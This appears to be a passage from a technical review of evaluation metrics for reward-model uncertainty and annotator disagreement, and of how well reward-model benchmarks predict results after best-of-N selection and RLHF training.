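A threshold of 23% may suit someone for whom checking a prediction is expensive. But the threshold also depends on the model's accuracy, and is 37% at 70% accuracy and α = 0.2. The score therefore penalizes the same caution differently in two models of different accuracy.

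### Bound calibration error and the filter

A second metric penalises intervals that are too narrow. One sorts the predictions into bins by their upper bound and checks whether responses win more often than the bound allows. The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) is

EBCE = Σ (n_b / n) × max(observed share in bin b − average upper bound in bin b, 0).

If the upper bounds in a bin average 0.80 and 86% of those responses win, the gap is 0.06. If 75% win, the gap is zero because the win rate is below the bound. Lower bounds give the same total, since the test set contains each pair in both orders. A model can get a perfect EBCE by always giving an upper bound of 1, but its intervals always overlap, so its ranking score is zero.

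*RewardUQ* uses this metric as a filter when choosing settings such as the learning rate. It first discards every candidate with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01 on about 1,000 validation pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, then picks the remaining candidate with the highest ranking score.

The filter makes it difficult to win with zero-width intervals. Such a model's upper bound equals its prediction. Each overestimate in one bin has a matching underestimate in the mirror-image bin, so the EBCE is half the ECE, and the model passes only if its ECE is at most 0.02. Even a perfectly calibrated model would often fail, because with 1,000 pairs spread evenly over ten bins, sampling noise produces an average EBCE of about 0.011, above the limit of 0.01.

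But the filter does not check whether the widths distinguish good predictions from bad ones. A calibrated point-estimate model could give every response the same small width, pass the filter and keep most of its ranking score. The filter is also used only to choose settings. The final comparison uses *RewardBench*, where ECE and EBCE typically stayed below 0.10 and 0.04, much looser limits than the filter's. EBCE rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbone.

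### What RewardUQ found

The comparison covers the four methods described earlier: 20 small heads on a frozen backbone, 8 adapters, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 patterns, and a Bayesian linear head. The backbones are Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are versions of Qwen3 already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. To save compute, the adapters and dropout are run only on backbones of up to 4 billion parameters. Each method is trained separately on UltraFeedback (62,000 pairs), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the Tulu 3 preference data (273,000).

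The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better after training on UltraFeedback. The backbone and its size mattered more than the method. Starting from a Skywork model especially helped the Bayesian head and the ensemble of heads, which depend on the features of a frozen backbone. On plain Qwen3, both did worse than the adapters and dropout. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

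The backbone matters partly because of how the ranking score is calculated. At α = 0.2, a model with zero-width intervals scores 0.24 if it is 70% accurate, 0.62 at 90% and 0.78 at 95%. A stronger backbone therefore raises the score even if the uncertainty estimates are worthless. On the separate metrics in *RewardUQ*, the Skywork backbones do have higher accuracy and more confident correct predictions. These results support the advice to start from a trained reward model, but they do not show that such a model's uncertainty estimates are better at identifying its errors.

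The methods are even harder to compare because the multiplier β is 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. The Bayesian uncertainty also depends on λ, the strength of the assumption that weights are small. For a feature that never varies in the training pairs, this uncertainty is proportional to 1/√λ, so it is ten times as large at λ = 0.001 as at λ = 0.1. *RewardUQ* searched over that range. Part of the Bayesian head's lead could therefore come from interval widths that happen to suit the score.

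### Measures that need no interval width

One can avoid choosing a width by checking only whether wrong predictions rank as more uncertain than correct ones. The AUROC for error detection is the probability that a randomly drawn wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly drawn correct one. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains, random uncertainty values give 0.5 on average and perfect separation gives 1. Multiplying every uncertainty by four does not change the AUROC, because the ranking stays the same.

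In the earlier accuracy example, the margins were 2.1, 0.3, 0.01, −0.2 and −4.0, so the first three predictions are correct and the last two are wrong. If a smaller absolute margin means more uncertainty, the wrong prediction at −0.2 is more uncertain than two of the three correct ones, and the wrong prediction at −4.0 is less uncertain than all three. The AUROC is therefore 2/6, or 0.33, which is worse than chance because of the very confident mistake at −4.0.

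This measure can also replace the ranking score for interval methods. A prediction stops being confident once β reaches

|r(A) − r(B)| / (u(A) + u(B)).

Ranking pairs by this ratio therefore tests a method at every β at once. If all responses have the same uncertainty, ranking by the ratio is the same as ranking by the margin.

*Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too favorable when errors are rare. Suppose a cutoff flags 80% of wrong predictions and 20% of correct ones. If 30% of 1,000 predictions are wrong, it flags 240 errors and 140 correct predictions, so 63% of the flags are right. If only 5% are wrong, it flags 40 errors and 190 correct predictions, so 17% of the flags are right. The AUROC can be the same in both cases. Average precision reflects the difference because it measures the share of flagged predictions that are errors as the cutoff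 varies. Its chance level is the error rate.

This matters on *RewardBench*, where a model with 95% accuracy makes only about 150 errors.

Another option is to drop the least certain pairs step by step and plot the accuracy on the remaining pairs. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) calls this plot an accuracy–rejection curve and summarizes it by the area under it. The curve is easy to interpret because it shows the accuracy a developer would get on the remaining pairs after handing a given share to someone else. Its height also depends on the accuracy before any pairs are dropped, so two models should be compared by their gains in accuracy unless they start from the same predictions.

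### The margin as a baseline

A point-estimate model also provides a measure of confidence, the size of its reward margin. Giving the model zero-width intervals ignores this information by treating all its predictions as equally certain.

*RewardUQ* lists the margin as an existing approach to uncertainty but leaves it out of the comparison. Evidence from sentiment analysis suggests that the margin would be hard to outperform. In the experiments of *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), low confidence ranked errors about as well as mutual information, which measures how much repeated predictions disagree. AUROCs for these two measures and for entropy ranged from 0.70 to 0.82. On one dataset, the error rate was 13% overall and 42% among the least confident tenth of predictions.

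Whether the margin or an epistemic estimate should better identify errors depends on where the errors come from. Suppose a model's predicted vote probabilities are exactly right, at 0.9 for half of the pairs and 0.6 for the other half, and each label is a single human vote. The model's choice will disagree with the label on 10% of the first half and 40% of the second, and these disagreements count as errors. Ranking pairs by margin gives an AUROC of 0.70. A perfect epistemic estimate would be zero for every pair, since the model has nothing left to learn, so its AUROC would be 0.50.

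Now suppose the labels are verified answers and the model gives every pair the same margin. The model is wrong on 10% of familiar questions and 40% of questions about Fortran, which its training data did not cover. The margin has an AUROC of 0.50 for detecting these errors, and an epistemic estimate that is higher for Fortran has 0.70. Verified labels therefore test epistemic estimates more fairly than human votes do, because human votes favour the margin and other measures of aleatoric uncertainty.

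In both cases the comparison should use one set of predictions, taken from the distributional model's mean rewards. The evaluator ranks the pairs twice, by the difference in means and by the model's full uncertainty estimate, and compares the two AUROCs. Two different models would make different errors, and the more accurate model's remaining errors may be harder to detect. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* computes confidence intervals for such differences by resampling the same items for both measures, which removes much of the noise.

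### Accuracy after dropping uncertain pairs

Lou and colleagues tested whether uncertainty identifies unreliable predictions by URM and by URME, an ensemble of three URMs. They measured uncertainty as the summed variances of the attributes for URM, and as the largest difference between two members' rewards for URME. They took 2,000 prompts from held-out validation data and removed cases in which the uncertainty of a response was above a threshold. Both models were more accurate when the threshold was low.

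The two thresholds are in different units, so the same threshold can leave different shares of the data for each model. Comparing the models would require measuring accuracy at equal coverage, the share of pairs kept. Both measures also describe single responses, so a threshold on each response would remove a pair whose responses both have wide distributions, even though one may be obviously better. The experiment does not include a baseline that filters pairs by the margin between their scores.

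Wang and colleagues report results by coverage for their diffusion model. For a pair of responses, they calculate the share p of reward samples in which one beats the other, and treat the pair as uncertain when p is close to 0.5. For best-of-N, they measure uncertainty as the estimated probability that the runner-up's reward exceeds the winner's.

| Test | All cases | Most certain 70% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
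| RMB helpfulness, pairs | 80.8 | 88.1 | +7.3 |
| RMB harmlessness, pairs | 74.0 | 78.5 | +4.6 |
| RMB helpfulness, best-of-N | 65.7 | 72.2 | +6.5 |
| RMB harmlessness, best-of-N | 61.2 | 68.2 | +7.0 |
| PPE correctness, average of five tasks | – | – | +2.8 |

These figures imply accuracy of about 64% on the dropped 30% of helpfulness pairs, compared with 88% on the rest, so the estimate clearly separates harder pairs from easier ones.

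However, filtering by an ordinary reward margin could produce a gain of the same size. Suppose a calibrated point-estimate model predicts 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65 on equal thirds of the pairs. Its accuracy is 80%, and dropping the third with the smallest margins raises it to 87.5%. p depends on both the difference between the mean rewards and their spread, so the gains could come entirely from the means. Wang and colleagues already had those means, so adding a baseline that filters by their difference would have taken almost no extra work.

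The gains on PPE are smaller, from 1.0 points on programming to 6.2 on mathematics, possibly because many PPE prompts have several correct responses among the 32. If the two highest-scoring responses are both correct, their rewards may be nearly equal, so the choice looks uncertain although either one would be right. On the general-knowledge questions, accuracy even fell from 63.7% to 62.9% as coverage dropped from 80% to 70%.

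### Uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

Epistemic uncertainty should be higher on inputs unlike the training data. This is easy to test without preference labels, but the result can easily be positive for the wrong reason.

Lou and colleagues used multiplication problems as unfamiliar inputs, reasoning that language models are poor at arithmetic. In one example, the prompt is to calculate 21343 × 39414, and the response is just the number 841213002. For comparison, they took familiar examples from HelpSteer2, the training data. URM predicted much wider distributions for the arithmetic, and URME's members disagreed more.

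The two sets differ in more than familiarity. The arithmetic responses are just numbers, while the HelpSteer2 examples are ordinary conversations, so the models could be reacting to format. Lou and colleagues also chose HelpSteer2 examples with consistent scores, for which a model trained on ratings should predict a narrow distribution regardless of familiarity. The three arithmetic answers they give as examples are all correct. High uncertainty about them may be reasonable for a model that cannot multiply, but does not show that the model ranks such answers wrongly.

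Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, used more natural data. PURM's uncertainty was lower on the Chat part of *RewardBench* than on two mathematics datasets, a legal one, a Chinese one and a Japanese one. Two baselines, an ensemble of five Bradley-Terry models and a model with several heads that predict variances, showed about the same uncertainty on all six datasets.

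PURM measures a response's uncertainty by how much its reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses. Sun and colleagues use overlap instead of the predicted standard deviation because, they argue, a standard deviation matters only relative to the differences between means. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation s and means d apart, the overlap is exp(−d² / (8s²)). With s = 1, it is 0.14 if the means are 4 apart and 0.88 if they are 1 apart.

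A dataset can therefore look uncertain because its responses are about equally good. Chat pairs usually contain one clearly better answer, and PURM ranks 96% of them correctly, so their mean rewards are probably far apart and their overlap low. The legal or Japanese responses may vary less in predicted quality. The ensemble's flat result may also be an artefact of how its uncertainty was measured. Sun and colleagues used the standard deviation of the five rewards, and if the members differ in their arbitrary constants, that adds a similar amount to the standard deviation for every response. Applying the overlap measure to all the models, after centring the ensemble's rewards, would make the comparison fairer.

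*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. Its reward model reads both responses together and predicts the margin directly, which avoids the arbitrary constants. An extra output layer estimates how far a pair lies from the training pairs. The model reports the raw margin g divided by the resulting uncertainty u, which is at least 1, so unfamiliar pairs get probabilities closer to 0.5.

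They trained the model on HelpSteer2 preferences and compared its uncertainty there with that on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The model was more uncertain on the benchmarks, even among pairs with similar reward margins, so smaller margins on unfamiliar data do not fully explain the result. Accuracy also fell as uncertainty (u) rose when they divided each benchmark into ten equal groups by u. This second comparison does not hold the margin constant, so pairs with a high u might also have small raw margins.

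Xu and colleagues then sent the most uncertain pairs to a language-model judge that reasons before it answers. This gave higher accuracy than sending randomly chosen pairs with the same number of judge calls. They selected pairs by u rather than by the margin because a small margin may mean that people disagree, in which case a better judge would not help much. This is plausible for human votes, but on benchmarks with a definite right answer, a small margin may also mark a mistake the judge could correct. Sending the judge the same number of pairs with the smallest |g| would test their argument.

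## Whether reward models detect annotator disagreement

Developers have to find the pairs that people disagree on before they can treat them differently from ordinary mistakes. Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether reward models can identify these pairs, using the individual annotations in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

### How often annotators disagree, and why

In MultiPref, four annotators compare two responses and mark one as significantly or slightly better, or call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rate each response separately on a scale from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treat a one-point difference between an annotator's two ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

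A pair of responses is classed as diverging if annotators favour different responses and at least one preference is significant. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs are diverging, and 11% have significant preferences on both sides. In HelpSteer2, the figures are 24% and 15%.

The 39% and 24% are not directly comparable, because a larger panel has more chances to include a dissenter.

Three of the researchers read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset to find the causes of disagreement. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

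| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A long list of factors or a short answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | A false claim that only some annotators notice | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans | 14% | 22% |
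| Different styles of refusal | Correcting a prejudiced question, with or without an apology | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether to describe physical punishment of pets | 16% | 0% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | Declining to evaluate a garbled sum or attempting it | 4% | 4% |

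With 50 pairs, a share of 24% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the datasets may not differ in how often errors matter. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the text. If a pair contains a long and a short answer, length is a natural explanation for a split vote, even if the actual cause was a careless annotator.

### Reward margins on divided pairs

A reward model that detected disagreement would have smaller margins on pairs where annotators diverge than on pairs where they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained several point-estimate models from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and found little difference between the two. A regression model trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings had an average margin of 1.57 on agreed pairs and 1.22 on diverging ones. On pairs with significant preferences on both sides, the margin was 1.34, which is closer to the margin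 for agreed pairs than to the 0.86 for pairs that most annotators called a tie.

When annotators split three to one, a model should give the majority's choice a probability of about 0.75, but the models barely distinguish such pairs from unanimous ones. Training on every annotation instead of the majority label didn't help. On MultiPref, it lowered the Bradley-Terry model's average confidence in the response it preferred from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. The model became less confident on both kinds of pair, much as it would if its temperature were raised.

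A language-model judge behaved similarly. It named a winner in 73.1% of MultiPref's agreed pairs and 73.8% of its diverging ones.

### Measuring detection

Zhang and colleagues then tested detection directly on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They report two metrics. Preference accuracy is the share of individual annotators' preferences that the model predicts correctly. The other is the AUROC for ranking diverging pairs above agreed ones by a disagreement score, which each kind of model calculates in its own way:

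- For a **point-estimate model**, a smaller margin |r(A) − r(B)| means more disagreement.
- For a **mean-variance model**, the score is λ(s(A) + s(B)) − |μ(A) − μ(B)|, where Zhang and colleagues choose λ on 500 other pairs.
- A **classification model** predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 5. Its score multiplies the probabilities of a 1 and a 5, so it is high for responses that some people love and others hate.

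Suppose two response pairs both have mean rewards of 2.0 and 1.0, but both standard deviations are 0.3 in the first pair and 1.5 in the second. The margin is 1.0 for each pair, so a point-estimate model cannot distinguish them. With λ = 1, the mean-variance scores are −0.4 and 2.0, and the higher score indicates more annotator disagreement on the second pair.

The best mean-variance model also learns from more detailed labels. It treats a reward difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. It learns to match the share of annotators who gave each label. The fixed thresholds set a scale for the spread of reward differences, which labels that record only the winner do not. For example, if the mean difference is zero and its standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators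 will choose a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 13% ties and 62% significant preferences, split evenly between the two responses. A model trained only on winners would predict that each response wins 50% of the time in both cases.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
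| Nemotron, 70 billion | 63.8% | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all annotations | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression, aggregated ratings | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression, all annotations | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Mean-variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, detailed labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
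| Classification | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 0.16 over standard reward models. That matches the difference between the classification model and the best point-estimate model on HelpSteer2, and between the better mean-variance model and the majority-label Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref. The two mean-variance models differ greatly in accuracy, so the choice of labels and loss matters at least as much as predicting a variance.

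Even an AUROC of 0.648 is modest, since the model still ranks a pair that annotators agreed on as more divisive than one they disagreed on about a third of the time. But it may be enough to find the most divisive prompts. Zhang and colleagues used the classification model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by a language-model judge, and read the 50 it ranked most divisive. In 42% of them, some responses complied and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. These results would be more informative alongside the same figures for 50 random prompts.

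### A stronger baseline for point-estimate models

All the point-estimate models have an AUROC below 0.5, so their margins tend to be slightly larger on diverging pairs. A developer could reverse the score and treat large margins as a sign of disagreement, which turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x. Nemotron's 0.400 would become 0.600, close to the mean-variance model's 0.615. The Bradley-Terry model trained on all MultiPref annotations would reach 0.562, higher than the mean-variance model trained only on winners.

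The 500 development pairs available for choosing λ in the mean-variance models could also have been used to decide whether to reverse each point-estimate model's score. Making that decision from the test results would be cheating. If the positive cases are the 11% of MultiPref pairs with significant preferences on both sides, the test contains about 55 of them, and each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. In that case, Nemotron's result is probably a real effect, but most of the others could be chance. A gap of 0.015 between two models is too small to be meaningful at this sample size.

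A plausible reason for the reversal is that people can hold strong opposite preferences only about responses that differ a lot, for example in length, and reward models also tend to have large margins on such pairs. A detector based only on the difference in length would therefore be a useful control, especially as length plays a role in about 40% of the diverging pairs.

Reversal helps the models on HelpSteer2 much less. The best point-estimate model there would reach 0.519, well below the classification model's 0.648. But the classification model learns from the full distribution of ratings, so a fairer comparison would be with a model that has the same backbone and annotations, and a small output layer trained to predict directly whether a pair is diverging. If this model did as well, developers could keep a point-estimate model for the reward and add a separate detector.

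### Disagreement about a response and about a pair

Annotators can disagree about how to rate each of two responses but agree on which is better. Suppose a prompt asks for a crude limerick. Response A is a crude limerick, and response B is the same limerick with one rhyme missing. Half of the annotators enjoy crude humour and rate A 5 and B 4. The other half dislike it and rate A 2 and B 1. All of them prefer A, even though the ratings of each response have a standard deviation of 1.5.

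A Gaussian model with the correct means and standard deviations gets this pair wrong. It treats the two rewards as independent and predicts that only Φ(1/√(1.5² + 1.5²)), or 68%, of people prefer A. The missing piece is the correlation ρ between the two ratings, which changes the variance of the difference to

s(A)² + s(B)² − 2ρ s(A) s(B).

Here ρ is 1, so the variance is zero and the prediction is correct. Zhang and colleagues include this term in training, but they estimate ρ from the share of annotators who called a tie. No annotator calls a tie between the limericks, so their estimate would be zero. At test time they use only the means and standard deviations, so their method would classify the pair as divisive.

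Conversely, annotators can split evenly over a pair of responses even when their ratings of each response are identical. For example, everyone may rate two summaries 4, while half slightly prefer the shorter one and half the longer one.

A developer who wants to avoid responses that some users will hate needs to know how much ratings of each response vary, while one who wants to predict votes needs to know how annotators split on each pair. HelpSteer2 can test both, because the same annotators rate both responses. The classification model's score describes the spread of ratings for a single response, but the AUROC tests how well that score identifies pairs that divide annotators. Wang and colleagues compared their diffusion model's reward distributions with repeated human annotations and found that the distributions had more separate peaks where people disagreed more. This suggests that the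 model captures disagreement about single responses, but doesn't show that it can identify divided pairs.

### Training on soft labels

Fang and colleagues tested whether vote shares make better training labels than majority votes. They used MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, a synthetic dataset in which ten reward models act as annotators. A tie counts as half a vote for each side. The table shows results on PPE's human votes for models with 8 billion parameters. Always predicting an even split would give a log loss of 0.693.

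| Model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: log loss | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 59.9% | 0.911 | 60.0% | 0.669 |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 60.4% | 0.663 | 60.4% | 0.732 |
| Gaussian, soft labels | 60.9% | 0.660 | 60.4% | 0.754 |
| Gaussian with two anchors | 61.3% | 0.652 | 61.5% | 0.659 |

Soft labels greatly reduced log loss after training on MultiPref but increased it after training on HelpSteer2. With a 1-billion-parameter backbone, they helped on three of the four datasets and made no difference on HelpSteer2. Accuracy barely changed in the table, so the differences in log loss may come mostly from the scale of the margins, which fitting a temperature could correct.

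Adding a variance to the soft-label model made little difference. Fang and colleagues found that the Gaussian model's standard deviations carried little separate information about disagreement because they were strongly correlated with its mean rewards. Anchors weakened this correlation and improved the scores. But the anchor labels in this version came from a Skywork reward model that scores 66.5% on the same votes, more than any model in the table. Training a Bradley-Terry model with the same extra labels would show how much of the improvement came from the labels themselves.

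None of this tests whether the models can identify pairs on which annotators disagree. Fang and colleagues also discarded every pair with a tied vote, so the models never trained on the clearest examples of disagreement.

### An ensemble that votes like the annotators

Halpern and colleagues use an ensemble to represent differences among people rather than uncertainty about a single true reward. Each member ranks the responses and has a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the members that rank one above the other equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 75% of annotators prefer A to B, the members that rank A above B should have 75% of the weight.

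A small ensemble can come close to the annotators' vote shares. If each of its k members copied the preferences of a randomly drawn annotator, the expected squared error on a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of annotators who prefer the first response. That is at most 1/(4k), or about 0.03 for eight members. Real annotators' complete preferences are unknown, so Halpern and colleagues train one reward model on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining errors, and readjust all the ensemble weights after each addition.

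They did this with up to eight models built on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) for each of four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a set of Reddit summaries. On held-out prompts, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single deterministic model, which always picks the majority's favourite with full confidence, and gains levelled off at about six models.

That benchmark is easy to beat. If the majority has a share p, the deterministic model's squared error is (1 − p)², while always predicting an even split has an error of (p − 0.5)². The first minus the second is 0.75 − p. Predicting 50% for every pair would therefore beat the supposed limit by 0.12 in MultiPref, where the majority share averages 63%, and by about 0.01 in HelpSteer2, where it averages 74%. Two members with opposite rankings and equal weights would make this prediction without having learned anything.

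The Reddit result is better evidence. The average majority there is 84%, so predicting an even split would score 0.09 worse than the limit, and the ensemble must have learned something about individual pairs to beat it. But an ordinary Bradley-Terry model isn't bound by this limit either, because it can predict a split vote. The ensemble still hasn't been compared with a single model trained on soft labels and scored by its predicted probabilities.

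The ensemble members ranked new responses differently from one another, but may not correspond to real groups of people. If half of the annotators prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, the vote shares do not show whether these are the same people, so many different ensembles fit the same shares.

### Information or noise

Some researchers think a reward model should predict how annotators' votes split. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues, about labels in general, that the distribution of annotations is the ground truth where uncertainty is genuine. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that merging the votes determines whose interpretation the model is trained on. Halpern and colleagues worry that training then amplifies the majority's view, although they accept that on highly contested questions a neutral answer may be better than one that mirrors the population.

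Others try to remove disagreement. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a true label for each pair and a reliability score for each annotator, and reports that this improves alignment. The method may, however, score someone with unusual but stable tastes as unreliable. Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on conflicting preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text format, and that training on clear, consistent preferences improved results on every benchmark. But most of those benchmarks test comparisons with clear winners, so they give little credit for representing disagreement.

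*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data are noise. Annotators on that data disagree about 37% of the time, so the estimate may count much ordinary disagreement as error.

The causes that Zhang and colleagues found favour the first view, since errors played a role in only 14% and 24% of the diverging pairs they read. Differences between groups of annotators would also support it. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared MultiPref's two expert annotators with its two crowdworkers on 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. But with only two annotators per group, chance alone could produce this figure. If every annotator, expert or not, had an 82% chance of choosing the more popular response, two unanimous groups would still disagree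 about 9% of the time. Shuffling the annotators between the groups would show how much of the 9.2% reflects expertise.

The best evidence for noise in annotations comes from asking people the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgments after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were the least consistent. If the two judgments are independent, 68% is the expected rate for people who choose their usual favourite 80% of the time. Four such people with identical tastes would produce at least one dissenting vote on 59% of pairs, so a single dissenter is weak evidence of a difference in taste. Pairs with significant preferences on both sides are harder to explain as noise.

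*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) says that annotations range from stable preferences to answers with no preference behind them, and that the field lacks tools to tell where a given annotation falls. Repeated judgments could at least separate the two on average. Suppose several people judge each pair twice, and let q be a person's probability of choosing A. The rate at which people agree with themselves, minus the rate at which they agree with each other, equals twice the variance of q between people. If these rates were 68% and 60% on a pair, the variance of q would be 0.04 and the total variance of a single vote would be 0.20. Stable differences between people would then account for a fifth of the total variance, and inconsistency within each person for the rest. A model that detects disagreement could be tested on each part separately.

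## How well benchmark scores predict results in use

Developers use benchmarks to choose a reward model because testing the candidates directly would require training and evaluating a policy with each one. This works only if reward models with higher scores also give better results in use. Researchers usually check this with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 when results rise in a straight line with benchmark scores, −1 when they fall in a straight line, and 0 when there is no such trend.

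### Nine reward models judged by voters

Frick and colleagues used human votes to test how well benchmark scores predict results in use. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different reward model. For each of 8,000 prompts, the language model generated 16 responses. The response that the reward model scored highest became the chosen response, and one from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected response. The researchers then trained the copy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the resulting models.

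The table shows the Arena rating of each trained copy next to three benchmark results for its reward model. "Model ranking" is the rank correlation between the reward model's ordering of 20 language models and the voters' ordering.

| Reward model | Arena rating | Accuracy, human votes | Accuracy, correctness | Model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 69% | 0.93 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 62% | 0.91 |
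| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 62.1% | 60% | 0.76 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 64% | 0.69 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 60.6% | 61% | 0.89 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 61% | 0.88 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 56% | 0.95 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 61.0% | 63% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron 340B | 1172 | 59.3% | 61% | 0.86 |

The untrained model's rating was 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. The 44-point gap between the top and bottom copies means voters would prefer the top one about 56% of the time.

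Accuracy on human votes predicted the ratings better than the other metrics calculated on those votes. Calculated from the published scores, its correlation with the ratings is 0.71, compared with 0.60 for average accuracy on the correctness pairs. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings for these nine models.

The last column of the table was almost unrelated to the ratings. The Skywork Gemma model ordered the 20 language models better than any other reward model here, yet it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs. Averaging hundreds of comparisons per language model cancels many errors, but a policy learns from the individual comparisons, including the wrong ones.

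Nine reward models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval around 0.71 runs from about 0.08 to 0.93. The correlation falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models, which four of the PPE authors helped develop. The benchmark votes, most of the training prompts and the final ratings all come from Chatbot Arena, so the correlation may be weaker for a developer with different users.

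Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy exploits whatever area its reward model judges badly. This is plausible, but they compared a dozen metrics over a dozen domains, so some high correlations could be due to chance. With nine models, a metric unrelated to the ratings has a 2.5% chance of correlating with them above 0.67. Among 20 independent metrics of this kind, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%.

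### Best-of-16 and PPO give different answers

Malik and colleagues examined selection and reinforcement learning separately. For selection, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven evaluations, which cover mathematics, programming, factual questions and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's average score on *RewardBench 2* and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87. Of the benchmark's domains, Factuality was the best single predictor of that quality.

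The generator was fairly weak by design, because stronger language models answered so many of the questions correctly that the choice among 16 responses mattered little, and the results for different tasks stopped correlating even with each other. The 0.87 therefore applies to a setting where many of the responses the reward model chooses from are wrong.

*RewardBench 2* also tests reinforcement learning, training the same language model by proximal policy optimization (PPO) with each of 17 of its own reward models and averaging the results over nine tasks. Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17, 72.6, raised that average only to 54.5. Another, which scored 49.8 on the benchmark, raised it to 60.2.

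The 17 models include the three trained on flipped labels, which affect the correlations here even more than they affected the correlations between benchmarks discussed earlier. The next table shows how five benchmarks correlate with both kinds of result, with and without those three models, calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | Best-of-16, all 17 | Best-of-16, without the three | PPO, all 17 | PPO, without the three |
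|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.89 | −0.29 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.78 | −0.72 |

Every benchmark correlates negatively with PPO results when three of the 17 models are excluded. With all 17 included, every benchmark appears to predict PPO results well. The worst of the three brought the policy down to 38.0, and a single point that far from the rest can produce a high correlation almost by itself. A benchmark that identifies such a model is useful, but nobody would be deciding between that model and a normal one.

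The correlations stay positive for best-of-16. Among the 14 remaining models, PPE's human votes predict the results better than *RewardBench 2* does, even though the best-of-16 tasks mostly test correctness. With so few models, the difference could be due to chance.

### The reward model's family

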